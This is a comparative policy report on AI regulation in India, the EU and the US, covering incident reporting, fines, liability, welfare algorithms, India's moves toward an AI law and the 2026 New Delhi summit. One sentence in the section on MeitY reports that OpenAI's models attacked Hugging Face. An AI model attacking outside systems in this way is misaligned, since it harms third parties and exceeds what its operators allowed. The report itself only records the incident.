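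The draft is stricter than the national Guidelines, which leave incident reporting voluntary. It also avoids licences, which the drafting committee dislikes, by having the company's own officer approve the system instead of TRAI.

However, TRAI has not yet defined the severity levels or set deadlines for reports, according to Free Press Journal's *Human Oversight, Incident Reporting Mandatory*. If severity depends mainly on how many subscribers lose service, TRAI may never hear about the clinic. The consultation closed on 27 November, and the draft is not yet binding.

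### Who enforces in the EU and the US

The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models and some of the systems that developers build on their own models. National authorities supervise most other AI. Anyone who believes a company has broken the AI Act can complain to a national authority, and consumer organisations can bring collective lawsuits. The AI Office has far more legal power than AIGEG, but the Commission is still planning its investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI.

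The US has no equivalent of the EU's AI Office. The FTC instead applies a 1914 statute, later amended, against unfair and deceptive business practices. In 2023 it used this statute, rather than a law specific to AI, when it accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using facial recognition that wrongly identified customers as shoplifters. Rite Aid agreed to a five-year ban on using the technology for surveillance.

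In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. It had reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, as Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. Anthropic warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

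The investigation shows that a general statute can apply to a developer's promises about safeguards. A developer that promises strong safeguards and knowingly sells a product without them may have deceived its customers. But how the FTC uses its general powers depends heavily on its leaders' priorities. In December 2025 the agency cancelled an order against Rytr, an AI writing service, partly because the order conflicted with Trump's policy of removing burdens on AI. Less than a year later it was investigating two of the largest developers under the same statute.

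State attorneys general can act when the federal government does not. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million after the Massachusetts attorney general accused it of failing to test its AI lending model for unfair effects on Black and Hispanic applicants. Three months earlier, Trump had told federal agencies to give such cases low priority.

Private lawsuits also put pressure on companies. Derek Mobley, a Black job seeker over 40, sued Workday, which sells hiring software, after more than a hundred employers that used the software rejected him. A federal court in California let him argue that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, and in May 2025 it allowed other applicants over 40 to join his age discrimination claim. The court had not decided whether the software discriminated, but Mobley had already got further than most rejected applicants in India could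 expect to get against a software company.

### The maximum fine for one lender

Consider a lender with worldwide turnover of €2 billion a year. For a large company, the AI Act sets the maximum fine as follows:

maximum fine = the higher of (fixed sum) and (percentage × worldwide annual turnover)

If the lender neglects its duties as the deployer of a high-risk system, the fixed sum is €15 million and the percentage is 3%. The maximum is therefore 3% of €2 billion, or €60 million. For a prohibited practice, the figures are €35 million and 7%, which gives a maximum of €140 million.

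India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act sets only fixed maximum penalties. The highest is 2.5 billion rupees (about €22.7 million at an assumed rate of 110 rupees to the euro), for failing to take reasonable security measures against a data breach. Most other violations, such as using personal data without the required consent, carry a maximum penalty of 500 million rupees (about €4.5 million).

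American penalties often depend on the number of violations. If the lender is not a bank, the FTC can enforce the federal law against credit discrimination and seek up to $53,088 (the 2025 rate) for each knowing violation. If a court counted 1,000 unlawful rejections as separate violations, the maximum would be about $53 million, or €46 million at an assumed $1.15 to the euro. Other federal agencies have their own penalties for banks.

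| Law | Calculation | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk duties | Higher of €15 million and 3% × €2 billion | €60 million |
| AI Act, prohibited practice | Higher of €35 million and 7% × €2 billion | €140 million |
| India, data security | 2.5 billion rupees ÷ 110 | €22.7 million |
| India, most other data breaches of the Act | 500 million rupees ÷ 110 | €4.5 million |
| US credit discrimination, 1,000 violations | 1,000 × $53,088 ÷ 1.15 | €46 million |

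India's maximum fine for poor data security is higher than the AI Act's maximum fine for neglecting high-risk duties when a company's turnover is below about €760 million. The two fines are for different failures, though, and India's data protection act has no fine for an unfair lending decision as such.

India's penalties and the AI Act's high-risk duties have not started, so the lender cannot yet be fined under either. The American credit law and the GDPR already apply, and the lender could be fined up to €80 million (4% of its turnover) under the GDPR. In India, the Reserve Bank can already penalise a lender that breaks its binding Directions.

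These are upper limits, and actual penalties are usually much smaller. Earnest paid $2.5 million, which a large lender could treat as an ordinary business cost. The order to change its practices and keep testing its models may have affected Earnest more than the payment did.

### India's graded liability

Liability rules determine who must compensate the victim. The Indian committee recommended a graded system, in which a company's responsibility depends on what it did, how much risk it could anticipate, and how carefully it acted.

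Suppose the Bengaluru lender's software rejects reliable borrowers because the developer trained it on faulty records. The developer should bear most of the responsibility if it knew about the fault and hid it, but the lender should bear more if it ignored the developer's warning. Dividing responsibility this way is fair to the companies, but it can be hard on the borrower, who would have to find out what each company knew. TRAI's approach is simpler for the victim because the phone company is responsible for the result and can then seek money from its supplier under their contract.

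The committee did not say how large each share should be or whether a careful company must pay when its AI causes unexpected harm. It listed clear liability rules among its short-term tasks, but India has not yet adopted them.

#### Tolerance for first mistakes

The committee also noted that the Reserve Bank's FREE-AI committee had recommended that financial supervisors take a "tolerant" stance towards "first time/one-off aberrations". AI systems can produce unexpected results even when a company takes reasonable precautions. If supervisors punish every such result, banks may avoid AI or hide their mistakes.

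The FREE-AI committee attached conditions to its proposed leniency that are easy to miss in the Guidelines' shorter account. A lender would have to use safeguards such as audits and incident reporting, and it would lose the leniency if it was grossly negligent, repeated the breach or failed to fix a known problem. Even if the supervisor was lenient, the lender would still be liable to compensate customers for their losses.

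A more serious difficulty is deciding what counts as one mistake. A faulty model can reject 10,000 loan applicants before anyone notices, which no single loan officer could do by misreading a file. If the Reserve Bank treats all those rejections as a single first-time error, the lender could escape punishment. The number of people harmed and the time the lender took to notice would be better guides to the penalty than whether the model had failed before.

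#### Chatbots and safe harbour

Safe harbour protects a platform from liability only for what other people post. If a user falsely posts that a Pune doctor has a criminal record, the platform can normally claim this protection as long as it meets its legal duties.

The position is different if a chatbot invents the criminal record. The user asked a question but did not write the accusation, so there may be no third-party content to protect. The developer could reply that the user's prompt started the process. The committee wanted Parliament to settle this uncertainty.

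Losing safe harbour would not make the developer automatically liable. The doctor would still have to show that the answer was defamatory and that the developer was legally responsible for it, which can be difficult. In the United States, the radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI after a journalist received a ChatGPT answer containing the false claim that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because the journalist had not believed the answer and Walters had shown no negligence or damage.

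For now, Indian courts apply existing law case by case. Nadkarni describes two actors who went to court over AI deepfakes in April 2026. The Bombay High Court indicated that it would order the removal of material exploiting Kartik Aaryan's likeness, and the Delhi High Court barred people from using Allu Arjun's. Aaryan had also claimed 150 million rupees in damages. The courts acted quickly, but both men are film stars with valuable public images and the money to sue. Removing a deepfake also does not compensate anyone for the harm already done.

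### Product liability in the EU and tort law in the US

The AI Act does not give victims a general right to compensation. In 2022, the Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive that would have made it easier to prove that an AI system caused harm, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025 after the member states failed to agree.

The EU still has its revised product liability directive, which member states must apply to products sold after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. A victim must show that the product was defective and caused her harm, but she does not have to prove that the developer was careless. Courts can order the developer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

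The directive would help a patient injured by a faulty AI diagnosis, but it covers only death, injury, recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. A refused loan or a discriminatory decision does not qualify on its own. The applicant in Munich would have to claim under discrimination law or the GDPR, which allows compensation if the bank's unlawful use of her data caused her harm.

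In the US, state courts make most tort law, the law on compensating people for wrongful harm. A victim can argue that a company was negligent or sold a defective product. Courts have not resolved whether software counts as a product, but in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother's product liability claims proceed against Character.AI, whose chatbot she blamed for her son's suicide. The company later agreed to settle. Section 230, the American version of safe harbour, may not protect chatbots either, for much the same reason as in India.

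American victims have some practical advantages. They can demand the defendant's internal documents before trial, and lawyers often take injury cases for a share of any award. Juries can also award punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss to punish the defendant. But tort law does not usually compensate purely financial losses, so a rejected borrower would rely on the credit discrimination statute. It lets her recover her losses, plus up to $10,000 in punitive damages if she sues alone.

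India's Consumer Protection Act of 2019 allows product liability claims, but it excludes economic loss and does not clearly treat software as a product. Other routes to compensation are narrow. For example, the Reserve Bank's 2021 ombudsman scheme excluded complaints about a bank's commercial judgement, which ruled out many disputes over refused loans.

Section 43A of India's Information Technology Act lets people claim compensation from a company whose poor security exposes their sensitive data. In May 2027, the data protection act will remove this section and replace it with fines that go to the government. Companies may face larger penalties, but their victims will find it harder to recover any money.

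### Telangana's ration cards

This section has so far discussed claims against companies, but Samagra Vedika belonged to the state of Telangana. The system combined records on matters such as vehicles and property to identify families who seemed too wealthy for food aid. A widow in Hyderabad lost her subsidised rice because it confused her late husband with a car owner.

Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million ration cards between 2014 and 2019, according to Al Jazeera's 2024 investigation, although the system did not cause all of the cancellations. In April 2022 the Supreme Court ordered the state to check the cancelled cards again. By July officials had processed about 206,000 review requests and found about 15,500 of the families eligible, or 7.5%. That figure excludes families who never asked for a review, so it is not the system's overall error rate.

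India's food security act of 2013 requires states to have district grievance officers and a food commission, and courts can overturn unfair official decisions. Pattanaik's claim that no law required an official to look at the widow's case again is therefore slightly overstated. But in practice a family had to start the complaint, often without knowing why it had lost its ration card, and people who need subsidised rice can rarely wait years for a court.

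#### What India would require now

The Guidelines recommend human oversight and an accessible complaints process, but they do not bind Telangana. From May 2027 the data protection act will require organisations to keep personal data accurate if they are likely to use it to make a decision about someone. This duty could have applied to the false match, unless the government exempted the agency. The act also gives people a right to have their data corrected, but this right mainly covers data they have agreed to share and may not help with records the state combines to decide on benefits.

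AIGEG could also class such systems as "defer" until the underlying records improve, but its terms do not require state governments to comply. Pattanaik's wider criticism is that India has aimed nearly all its AI rules at companies. Under the telecom draft, for example, a phone company would have to record harm from an AI system that blocked a customer's number, but no similar rule would make Telangana record a family's loss of food.

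#### What the EU would require

Software that decides on public benefits is high-risk under the AI Act, so an authority using it would eventually have much the same duties as the Munich bank, including assessing the effect on people's rights and telling the family that it was using AI. It would also have to register its use of the system, and the family could ask for an explanation. Authorities have until August 2030 to comply for many systems already in use. People could also dispute whether software that matches names counts as AI.

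The EU's GDPR already requires personal data to be accurate and restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects, whether or not the software is called AI. People can ask for inaccurate data to be corrected and claim compensation for unlawful processing.

Strong legal rights do not always protect people. Dutch tax officials wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly by relying on a risk-scoring system that used nationality. Many of the accusations predated the GDPR, but existing laws against discrimination had not prevented them. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021 and offered affected parents at least €30,000 each.

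#### What the US would require

The strongest American protection dates from 1970, when the Supreme Court held in *Goldberg v. Kelly* that a state must offer a hearing before it stops welfare payments. Federal food aid rules also require notice, and a family that appeals in time can usually keep its benefits until the decision. An agency that relies on a match with federal records must normally verify the information independently before cutting benefits. These rules would probably have protected the widow better than the Indian rules or the AI Act, because she could have challenged the match while her family was still receiving food aid.

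They did not stop Michigan from making a similar mistake. Between 2013 and 2015, the state used an automated system to accuse tens of thousands of people of unemployment fraud, and a state review of about 22,000 cases found that 93% of the accusations were wrong. Michigan later agreed to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit, but by then some victims had lost wages and tax refunds or gone bankrupt.

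India could adopt the main safeguard without an AI law. It could require officials to check that records were matched correctly, give the reason in writing and hear the family's reply before stopping a family's rice ration. The rule would not need to define AI, and it would also cover mistakes by clerks, such as confusing two men with similar names.

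## Deciding when guidelines should become law

India's drafting committee planned for new AI laws if new risks emerged, but it did not say how serious a risk had to be or who would decide that. The decision fell to MeitY, which changed its position between December 2025 and June 2026. Meanwhile, the EU, which had started with a law, was deciding that a large part of it was due to take effect too early.

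### From no new law to a delayed consultation paper

On 5 November 2025 the committee advised against a separate AI law "at this stage". Business Standard reported that IT Secretary S. Krishnan promised at the launch that "if the need arises" the government "will not be found wanting". A month later he sounded more reluctant, preferring to avoid a new law "unless you absolutely have to", according to Rediff's *AI Regulation*. On 19 December the government told the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of Parliament, that India did not yet need a single law covering all sectors, as EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) reports.

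The electronics and IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, was the first to change course in public. "I do think there is a requirement for a new law," he said in June 2026, because the Information Technology Act dates from 2000 and the world of AI is very different (exchange4media's *AI era may need a new rulebook, says Vaishnaw* (2026)). Krishnan was a little less firm on 3 July, saying "probably the time has come to look at a separate legislation". He said officials could prepare a draft, but he could not comment on when a law would come out (DT Next's *Roll out of separate AI law in offing, says Krishnan*). Nadkarni reports that on 9 July he announced that MeitY would start drafting and consult the groups affected.

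On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month. He made a fuller case for a law on 23 October, arguing that AI's risks had crossed a threshold that called for legislation, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026). By then he promised the paper only in the "coming weeks".

The original deadline passed on 8 November. Four weeks later, MeitY had still not published the paper and blamed the delay on developments in advanced AI models. Hindustan Times noted on 6 December that the delay came amid global concerns over AI and encryption. The day before, Anthropic and OpenAI had said in a joint statement that they had restricted access to cryptographic weaknesses their models had found.

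Vaishnaw did not explain what had changed since December 2025. His first statement came just before the American order of 12 June that cut foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models, and before OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had attacked Hugging Face, so neither the order nor the disclosure can have prompted it.

However, Indian regulators were already worried about AI-enabled cyberattacks. In early June the Reserve Bank told banks to assess their defences against the cyber risks of frontier models and submit board-approved results by the end of the month. According to Nadkarni, its deputy governor said on 5 June that regulators were discussing models in the class of Anthropic's Mythos. This evidence is circumstantial, but it fits Krishnan's statement of 3 July, which he made at a cybersecurity conference.

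### What the paper may propose

The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026) lists the topics as safety, deepfakes, cybersecurity, harm to users, psychological disorders and skills training. The duties are less clear, since a paper on all of these topics could lead to a demanding law or to another set of principles.

The best guide to possible duties is an Indian Express report of 22 July, which Vision IAS's *Centre weighs curbs on AI autonomy, consent rules for deepfakes* (2026) summarises for civil service candidates. MeitY was considering:

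- a requirement to get people's consent before making synthetic media of them
- limits on what AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision, may do on their own and what data they may keep
- regulatory sandboxes for finance and public services, on which it would consult the Reserve Bank and the securities regulator, SEBI
- rules on when developers are liable for what their models produce

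No draft bill accompanied the report, and Anantam IAS's *India’s Emerging AI Law* (2026) sensibly treats these as proposals under examination.

The consent rule would work well for fake nudes, since hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to make one without asking. But it would also let politicians block satire about themselves. MeitY would need an exception for satire, and the February deepfake rules have already shown how hard it is to word one.

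A law could require a person to approve every payment an AI agent makes, but a shop that uses agents to order stock would then save little time. The law could instead set a spending limit, which the shop could write into the software. MeitY was studying Singapore's framework for AI agents, but that framework is voluntary, so officials would still have to decide which parts should carry penalties if breached.

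The form of the law is also undecided. Anantam IAS describes a standalone statute, while Nadkarni thought in July that the government might put the AI provisions into a long-planned revision of the Information Technology Act. The choice matters for liability, since Outlook India's *India's AI Legal Crisis* argues that the existing Act's liability rules for platforms do not fit AI companies. When an opposition MP asked whether chatbots qualify for safe harbour, the junior IT minister, Jitin Prasada, replied that it depends on the service and what the AI system does, which is too vague for a developer to plan a product around.

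Vaishnaw has also said that industry must take "primary responsibility" for the risks. He could mean that companies will be liable for harm, or that they will largely regulate themselves. Business Standard's *Govt to release draft AI regulation paper within 30 days* (2026) supports the second reading, since it quotes him as saying that industry would have to do most of the regulating. If so, India could pass an AI law and still keep much of its light-touch approach.

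### Whether India changed its plan

Krishnan presents the move as the original plan. He said in July that he and the minister had always intended to consider regulation "when the time is right", and that existing laws had been adequate for the first problems, such as deepfakes, but new threats might need a new law (Kumar, 2026, *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*). His earlier statements support this account. He said much the same on the day he launched the Guidelines (Gupta, *AI regulation in India when necessary, says IT secretary; innovation current priority*). Even in December, when he was most reluctant to regulate, he warned that the government would not stand by if AI caused harm (Outlook Money, *Govt prefers existing laws over new regulations to govern AI*).

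Some officials may have expected a law even earlier. Two days before the launch, Raj (2025) reported in Financial Express that MeitY would "soon" follow its deepfake rules with a full AI law. His unnamed sources argued that rules made under the Information Technology Act can go no further than the Act allows, so a court might strike them down, and that a new statute would give them a firmer basis. The sources were wrong about the timing, since the government told Parliament the following month that no such law was necessary, but the legal challenges they expected have begun, and two are now before the Delhi High Court.

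Nadkarni, however, wrote that the minister's June remark "seems to contradict" the government's earlier position. The order of events supports this view. The Guidelines called for first reviewing existing laws and making targeted amendments, as Mondaq's *AI Regulation in India* also notes. But MeitY began discussing a separate law after seven months, with no published review of the gaps and no sign of the incident database.

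The decision to consider a law is therefore consistent with the Guidelines, but MeitY has skipped most of the steps that were meant to come first. Skipping them may be justified, since a government should not wait for a database of cyberattacks before preparing for a model that can break into banks. The review of existing laws is harder to skip, because officials need to know which harms current laws miss before they can decide what a new one should add. IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026) mentioned the promised paper alongside the committee's call for this review, and the government's paper would be a natural place to publish the results.

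The committee could have avoided some of this argument by naming events that would trigger a law. For example, it could have promised a bill if courts disagreed about who was liable for a chatbot's answers, or if most large companies had not adopted a voluntary standard after two years. Without such tests, almost any date for a law would have been consistent with the plan.

### The EU's digital omnibus

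The EU had the opposite problem, because its lawmakers had fixed dates for the AI Act's duties in advance and preparations fell behind. Most high-risk duties were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but standards bodies had not finished the technical standards developers would use to comply, and some member states had not appointed their supervisors. On 19 November 2025, two weeks after India published its Guidelines, the European Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to several digital laws.

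The Commission also wanted to cut costs, and estimated that the whole package could save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. In July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause.

The European Parliament and the member states' governments accepted the delay but changed much of the rest:

| | Commission's proposal, November 2025 | Final law, July 2026 |
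|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties for listed uses, such as lending | Six months after the Commission confirms that standards are ready, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products | Twelve months after that confirmation, and by 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks from generators already on the market | 2 February 2027 | 2 December 2026 |
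| Registration of systems whose developers claim an exemption from the high-risk rules | Abolish it | Keep it |
| AI systems that make intimate images without consent | No new ban | Banned from 2 December 2026 |

The final law also eased some requirements for mid-sized companies and gave the Commission's AI Office a larger role in supervising systems that developers build on their own general-purpose models.

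The first row contains the most useful lesson for India. Under the Commission's proposal, the duties would have started when the standards were ready, and the Commission would have controlled the date. A bank in Munich could not have known whether to prepare for early 2027 or for December. Lawmakers chose a fixed date instead, which provides certainty but carries the risk that the standards will be late again.

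Critics objected to both the delay and the method. The wider package also proposed changes to the GDPR, and in November 2025 a total of 127 civil society groups and trade unions called it the largest rollback of digital rights in the EU's history. In January 2026 the EU's data protection authorities warned that abolishing registration would weaken accountability, and lawmakers agreed with them on this point. Without registration, a developer could decide privately that its hiring software was exempt, and regulators would have no list of such decisions to check.

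The delay harms people such as those wrongly rejected by credit-scoring software, who must wait 16 months longer for the AI Act's protections, although the GDPR still applies. The critics' broader description fits the final AI amendments less well, because lawmakers left the high-risk categories and the main requirements largely intact and added a ban. The omnibus shows that the EU set its timetable badly, but it is weak evidence that the duties themselves were a mistake, because companies have not yet had to comply with them.

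### Whether the three are converging

India is considering its first AI law, while the EU is loosening its own. Members of the US Congress have proposed federal rules for frontier models, but none has passed. Krishnan sees a global consensus that AI needs regulation. In July he told NDTV Profit that India had exchanged notes with the EU and Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on AI infrastructure and supply chains, on what such rules could look like (Prokerala).

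The three governments increasingly want to address some of the same problems. The clearest case is sexual deepfakes, on which all three already have binding rules. The next clearest is frontier models, although the EU has legal powers over them, the US federal government relies mainly on voluntary agreements, and India has only announced its intentions. Cyberattacks have done the most to bring the three together on frontier models, because a government that opposes regulation in general can still want to protect its banks from intruders.

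India, the EU and the US are not converging on stronger rules against discrimination. The EU has postponed its duties for lending and hiring software, Colorado has repealed its duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and India's proposed topics do not clearly include discrimination. Any common trend is towards stricter rules for the most dangerous models and slower or lighter rules for ordinary commercial uses.

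India's and the EU's approaches to AI regulation are moving closer together, but they may not meet soon. The EU's rules for general-purpose models are in force, and its postponed duties have a set start date. An Indian law would have to go through consultation, drafting and Parliament, and then probably wait for detailed rules. Parliament passed the data protection act in August 2023, and its main duties begin in May 2027, three years and nine months later. At that pace, an AI act passed in mid-2027 would not fully bind companies until 2031. India can move much faster when it amends existing rules, as it did for deepfakes, so the most urgent changes may come through amendments rather than a new law.

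### What critics want in an Indian act

The cyber lawyer Pavan Duggal called for a dedicated law before the minister did. In May 2026 he said the IT Rules and the seven sutras were welcome but "not enough", according to New Kerala's *India needs dedicated AI law as current legal framework inadequate* (2026). The main gaps, according to Outlook India's commentary, are accountability, security, bias, liability, transparency and the legal status of AI companies.

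Pattanaik proposes, more specifically, that India borrow the AI Act's risk-based design, learn from the EU's mistakes and build on its own digital public infrastructure, meaning shared state-backed systems such as Aadhaar for identity and UPI for payments. He objects to the present rules partly on democratic grounds, because a single ministry wrote them under an old statute and can reverse them as easily as it issued them.

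Risk levels would come with duties, unlike the committee's six categories. They would also let the government exempt most startups, whose products carry little risk. But somebody would have to list the high-risk uses without national incident records to draw on. Parliament could begin with a short list of uses where a mistake can deprive someone of food, work or medical care, and require regulators to review it every two years. The list would probably omit something important at first, as the EU's original proposal omitted general-purpose models.

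Pattanaik also demands that the law hold the state to the same standard as business. This would be a larger change than adopting risk levels, and it would cover systems such as Telangana's Samagra Vedika. Regulating the state's use of AI will become more pressing, since ministries have submitted about 762 suggestions for using AI, according to Nadkarni.

Public bodies can also fail to notice when AI misleads them. On 2 July 2026 the Supreme Court set aside decisions by a company law tribunal and its appeal tribunal because they relied on Supreme Court precedents that an AI system had invented. The parties were able to take their case to the Supreme Court, but few families who lose a ration card can do that.

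The government plans to let only companies on an approved list bid for national and state public AI projects. This could keep out careless suppliers, but it would not stop officials from trusting a wrong answer, as they did in Telangana. A power to exempt state agencies, like the one in the data protection act, could also weaken an AI law, because the government might use it for the police and security services, whose mistakes can be especially serious. The EU's AI Act covers the police but excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

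### The case for waiting

Companies have good arguments for delay. A new law might favour large firms with compliance departments, which was the startups' complaint about the March 2024 advisory. The EU's experience suggests that a law without finished standards makes companies spend money guessing how to comply. New technology may also make whatever Parliament passes outdated, which seems to worry MeitY. Krishnan said in July that the law had to keep pace with technology and that designing it would "take some time".

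Courts can settle some questions in the meantime. On 24 July the Delhi High Court refused the news agency ANI interim relief against OpenAI, finding at this preliminary stage that fair dealing covered OpenAI's storage of ANI's articles for training. This reading favours developers more than the drafting committee's does, and it gives them some reassurance without a new statute. But the ruling is not final, and a later decision could reach the opposite conclusion after companies have built their models.

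Waiting to legislate also exposes companies to improvised demands. In July 2026 MeitY asked WhatsApp to hold back optional usernames in India while the ministry examined whether criminals would misuse them. Nadkarni reports that this raised the question of whether officials were using safe harbour to approve products before launch. The feature has little to do with AI, but an AI developer could receive a similar request. A statute could say when officials may stop a launch, how long they may take and how a company can appeal. Companies that want predictable rules may therefore gain more from a narrow law than from no law.

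MeitY's reason for the December delay is convincing for only part of a future act. New code-breaking abilities may well change what a government should ask of frontier developers, and a few more weeks of work on that chapter could be worthwhile. But such advances will continue, so Parliament would do better to put the basic duties and powers in the act and let regulators update the technical tests. Other provisions, such as rules on how officials use AI to decide on benefits, do not depend on the latest models.

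## Persuading other countries to follow India's model

India presented its approach as an example for other developing countries at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, four months before its IT minister called for a new law. The summit was the fourth in a series of international meetings on AI and the first in the Global South.

The first summit, at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, dealt mainly with severe risks from the most capable models. The Indian hosts preferred to discuss how poorer countries could use AI. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, counted 15 references to AI safety in the Bletchley declaration, 14 in Seoul's, six in Paris's and none in New Delhi's.

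Singh and colleagues at Carnegie India describe India's position as a "third way" between the major AI powers, which usually means the US and China. Mohanty's middle path is between the US and the EU. The two descriptions should be tested separately, because a country can avoid depending on either American or Chinese technology and still regulate AI much as the US does.

### What India offered

India's main argument was that AI policy should serve development first. A country with few radiologists, for example, may save more lives by adopting a fairly good AI model for reading scans now than by spending years writing rules for it first. The argument is weaker for software that decides who gets food or credit. If Telangana's welfare system makes a mistake, it harms the poor families whom development is supposed to help.

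India also offered digital public infrastructure as a cheap route to adoption. The state builds shared systems such as Aadhaar and UPI once, and companies and departments then add their own services. *India's AI summit contradictions could undermine its credibility* (Mishra, 2026) gives the example of Bharat-VISTAAR, a multilingual AI tool that advises farmers by combining their identity records with information about crops. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) calls India's strategy pragmatic and effective, because few countries could afford to build everything AI needs, from chips to models.

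India's model is cheap for India partly because the country started building Aadhaar, its digital identity system, in 2009. A country without such a system would have to build one first, although it could use free software. It would also need safeguards. Mishra notes criticism that people without an Aadhaar number have lost access to food subsidies.

The third offer was shared access to computing, data and models. The summit produced two main schemes for this:

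- The Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI promotes wider access to these resources, but only voluntarily.
- The Global AI Impact Commons is a catalogue of AI projects that already work, with their results and the money, staff and technology they needed.

One entry in the catalogue describes Adalat AI, a system that Indian courts use. It needs few resources and suits countries with a similar legal tradition, and some African courts are now testing it. Carnegie India helped create the Commons, but its scholars acknowledge the weaknesses and want permanent funding, regular updates and entries on failed projects. Those entries might help a health ministry choosing software more than another success story would.

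The catalogue doesn't provide the chips needed to run the software. India wants 100,000 AI chips of its own by the end of 2026, but nothing it offered at the summit obliges it to share them.

### A declaration that binds nobody

The summit's declaration covers seven themes: access to AI resources, economic growth, security and trust, science, social empowerment, skills, and energy efficiency. It has no legal force. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026) describes the Charter as "voluntary and non-binding", and the countries that endorsed the declaration "take note" of the Charter. Only 25 countries and organisations endorsed the Charter, just over a quarter of the number that endorsed the declaration.

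The number of endorsers grew after the summit. News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported 88 countries and organisations on 21 February. The embassy lists 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund, and Singh and colleagues later counted 92 countries plus the same two organisations. By any of these counts, the declaration had the widest support of any in the series.

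The declaration's soft wording probably helped it attract endorsers. Vaishnaw said before publication that "we are just trying to maximize the number" of them, according to Common Dreams' *US Opposes AI Rules*. On security, the declaration approves of both "industry-led voluntary measures" and "appropriate policy frameworks", which covers both India's Guidelines and the EU's AI Act. The EU and all 27 of its member states could therefore sign without changing any laws, so their signatures are not evidence that they prefer India's approach.

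The US signed too, although it had refused to endorse the Paris statement a year earlier. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, led the American delegation and said in his speech, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). He argued that rules should be local, and that focusing on speculative risks protects established companies and keeps developing countries out of the AI economy.

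Brookings suggests that the US signature may show some openness to voluntary cooperation. Signing also required very little of the US, since the declaration created no international body and no duties.

Kratsios's views on domestic regulation were close to India's. Like the Indian drafting committee, he favoured updating existing rules and regulating AI by use and sector. He added that the administration wanted a national framework to protect children, workers and intellectual property. Delegates from other countries could reasonably have asked how India's approach was a third option, distinct from the American and European ones.

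### How European and American rules spread

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the EU's influence on rules elsewhere. One way it works is through companies that sell the same product inside and outside the EU. For example, a Bengaluru company that sells loan software in Munich will have to document it, log its operation and let staff overrule it. The company may then sell the same version in Nairobi, because maintaining two versions costs more. Kenya would get some of the benefit of European law without passing a similar law itself.

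The EU's influence also spreads when other legislatures copy its laws. Copying saves them drafting work and means their exporters have fewer sets of rules to learn.

The EU's influence through companies will be weak for high-risk AI until its rules for those systems take effect in December 2027. Developers can also switch off some safeguards outside Europe, which is easier with software than with cars. But other countries can copy the AI Act before it fully applies, and some have already copied parts of it.

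The US relies more on what it can sell. Kratsios offered partner countries:

- American chips, cloud services and models, with help in adapting them to local languages
- a way for local AI companies to join these export packages
- finance from American development and export agencies, and from a new World Bank fund
- volunteers from a new branch of the Peace Corps, to help public services use AI

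A government that depends on American suppliers may hesitate to regulate them, even though none of this requires it to adopt American law. *Brazil's Big Tech Bill Awaits House Vote* (Mann, 2026) reported growing US trade pressure while Brazil's lower house considered giving the competition authority special powers over the largest technology companies. The house passed the bill within days, according to The Rio Times' *Brazil's Lower House Passes Big Tech Bill* (2026), and the Senate decides next. The bill concerns competition rather than AI, but its passage in the house suggests that American pressure has limits, at least in a country as large as Brazil.

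The American offer also has a weakness, because a country can own a data centre and still lose access to the models that made it worth building. Kratsios said of American-built infrastructure, "They build it; it's yours." Four months later, the Commerce Department barred all foreigners from two of Anthropic's models. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French developer Mistral, had warned at the summit that every government needs access to the "turn-on and turn-off button", as Nolan (2026) reported in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*.

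India has fewer ways to spread its rules. Its market is large, but India places few requirements on foreign developers that they might then follow elsewhere. It also has no AI statute for other parliaments to copy. India can share software and experience, but countries can use these without adopting its rules. Ethiopia's digital identity system, for example, runs on open-source software developed in Bengaluru, but Ethiopia's 2024 data protection law lets people contest fully automated decisions, much as the EU's GDPR does. *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adams, Adeleke et al., 2026) cites that law as one of the few binding protections in the Global South.

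### What Vietnam, Kazakhstan, Peru and Brazil wrote

Four countries with recent laws or bills show what other governments chose:

| | Status | What resembles the EU | What resembles India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | Law in force since 1 March 2026 | Checks before launch, duties by risk level | Extra rules from each sector's ministry |
| Kazakhstan | Law in force since 18 January 2026 | Bans on certain uses, copyright opt-out | Shared computing and data from the state |
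| Peru | Binding decree of September 2025 | High-risk uses, impact assessments | A parent law that promotes AI for development |
| Brazil | Bill that the Senate passed in December 2024 | Risk levels, emphasis on fundamental rights | Payment for copyright owners |

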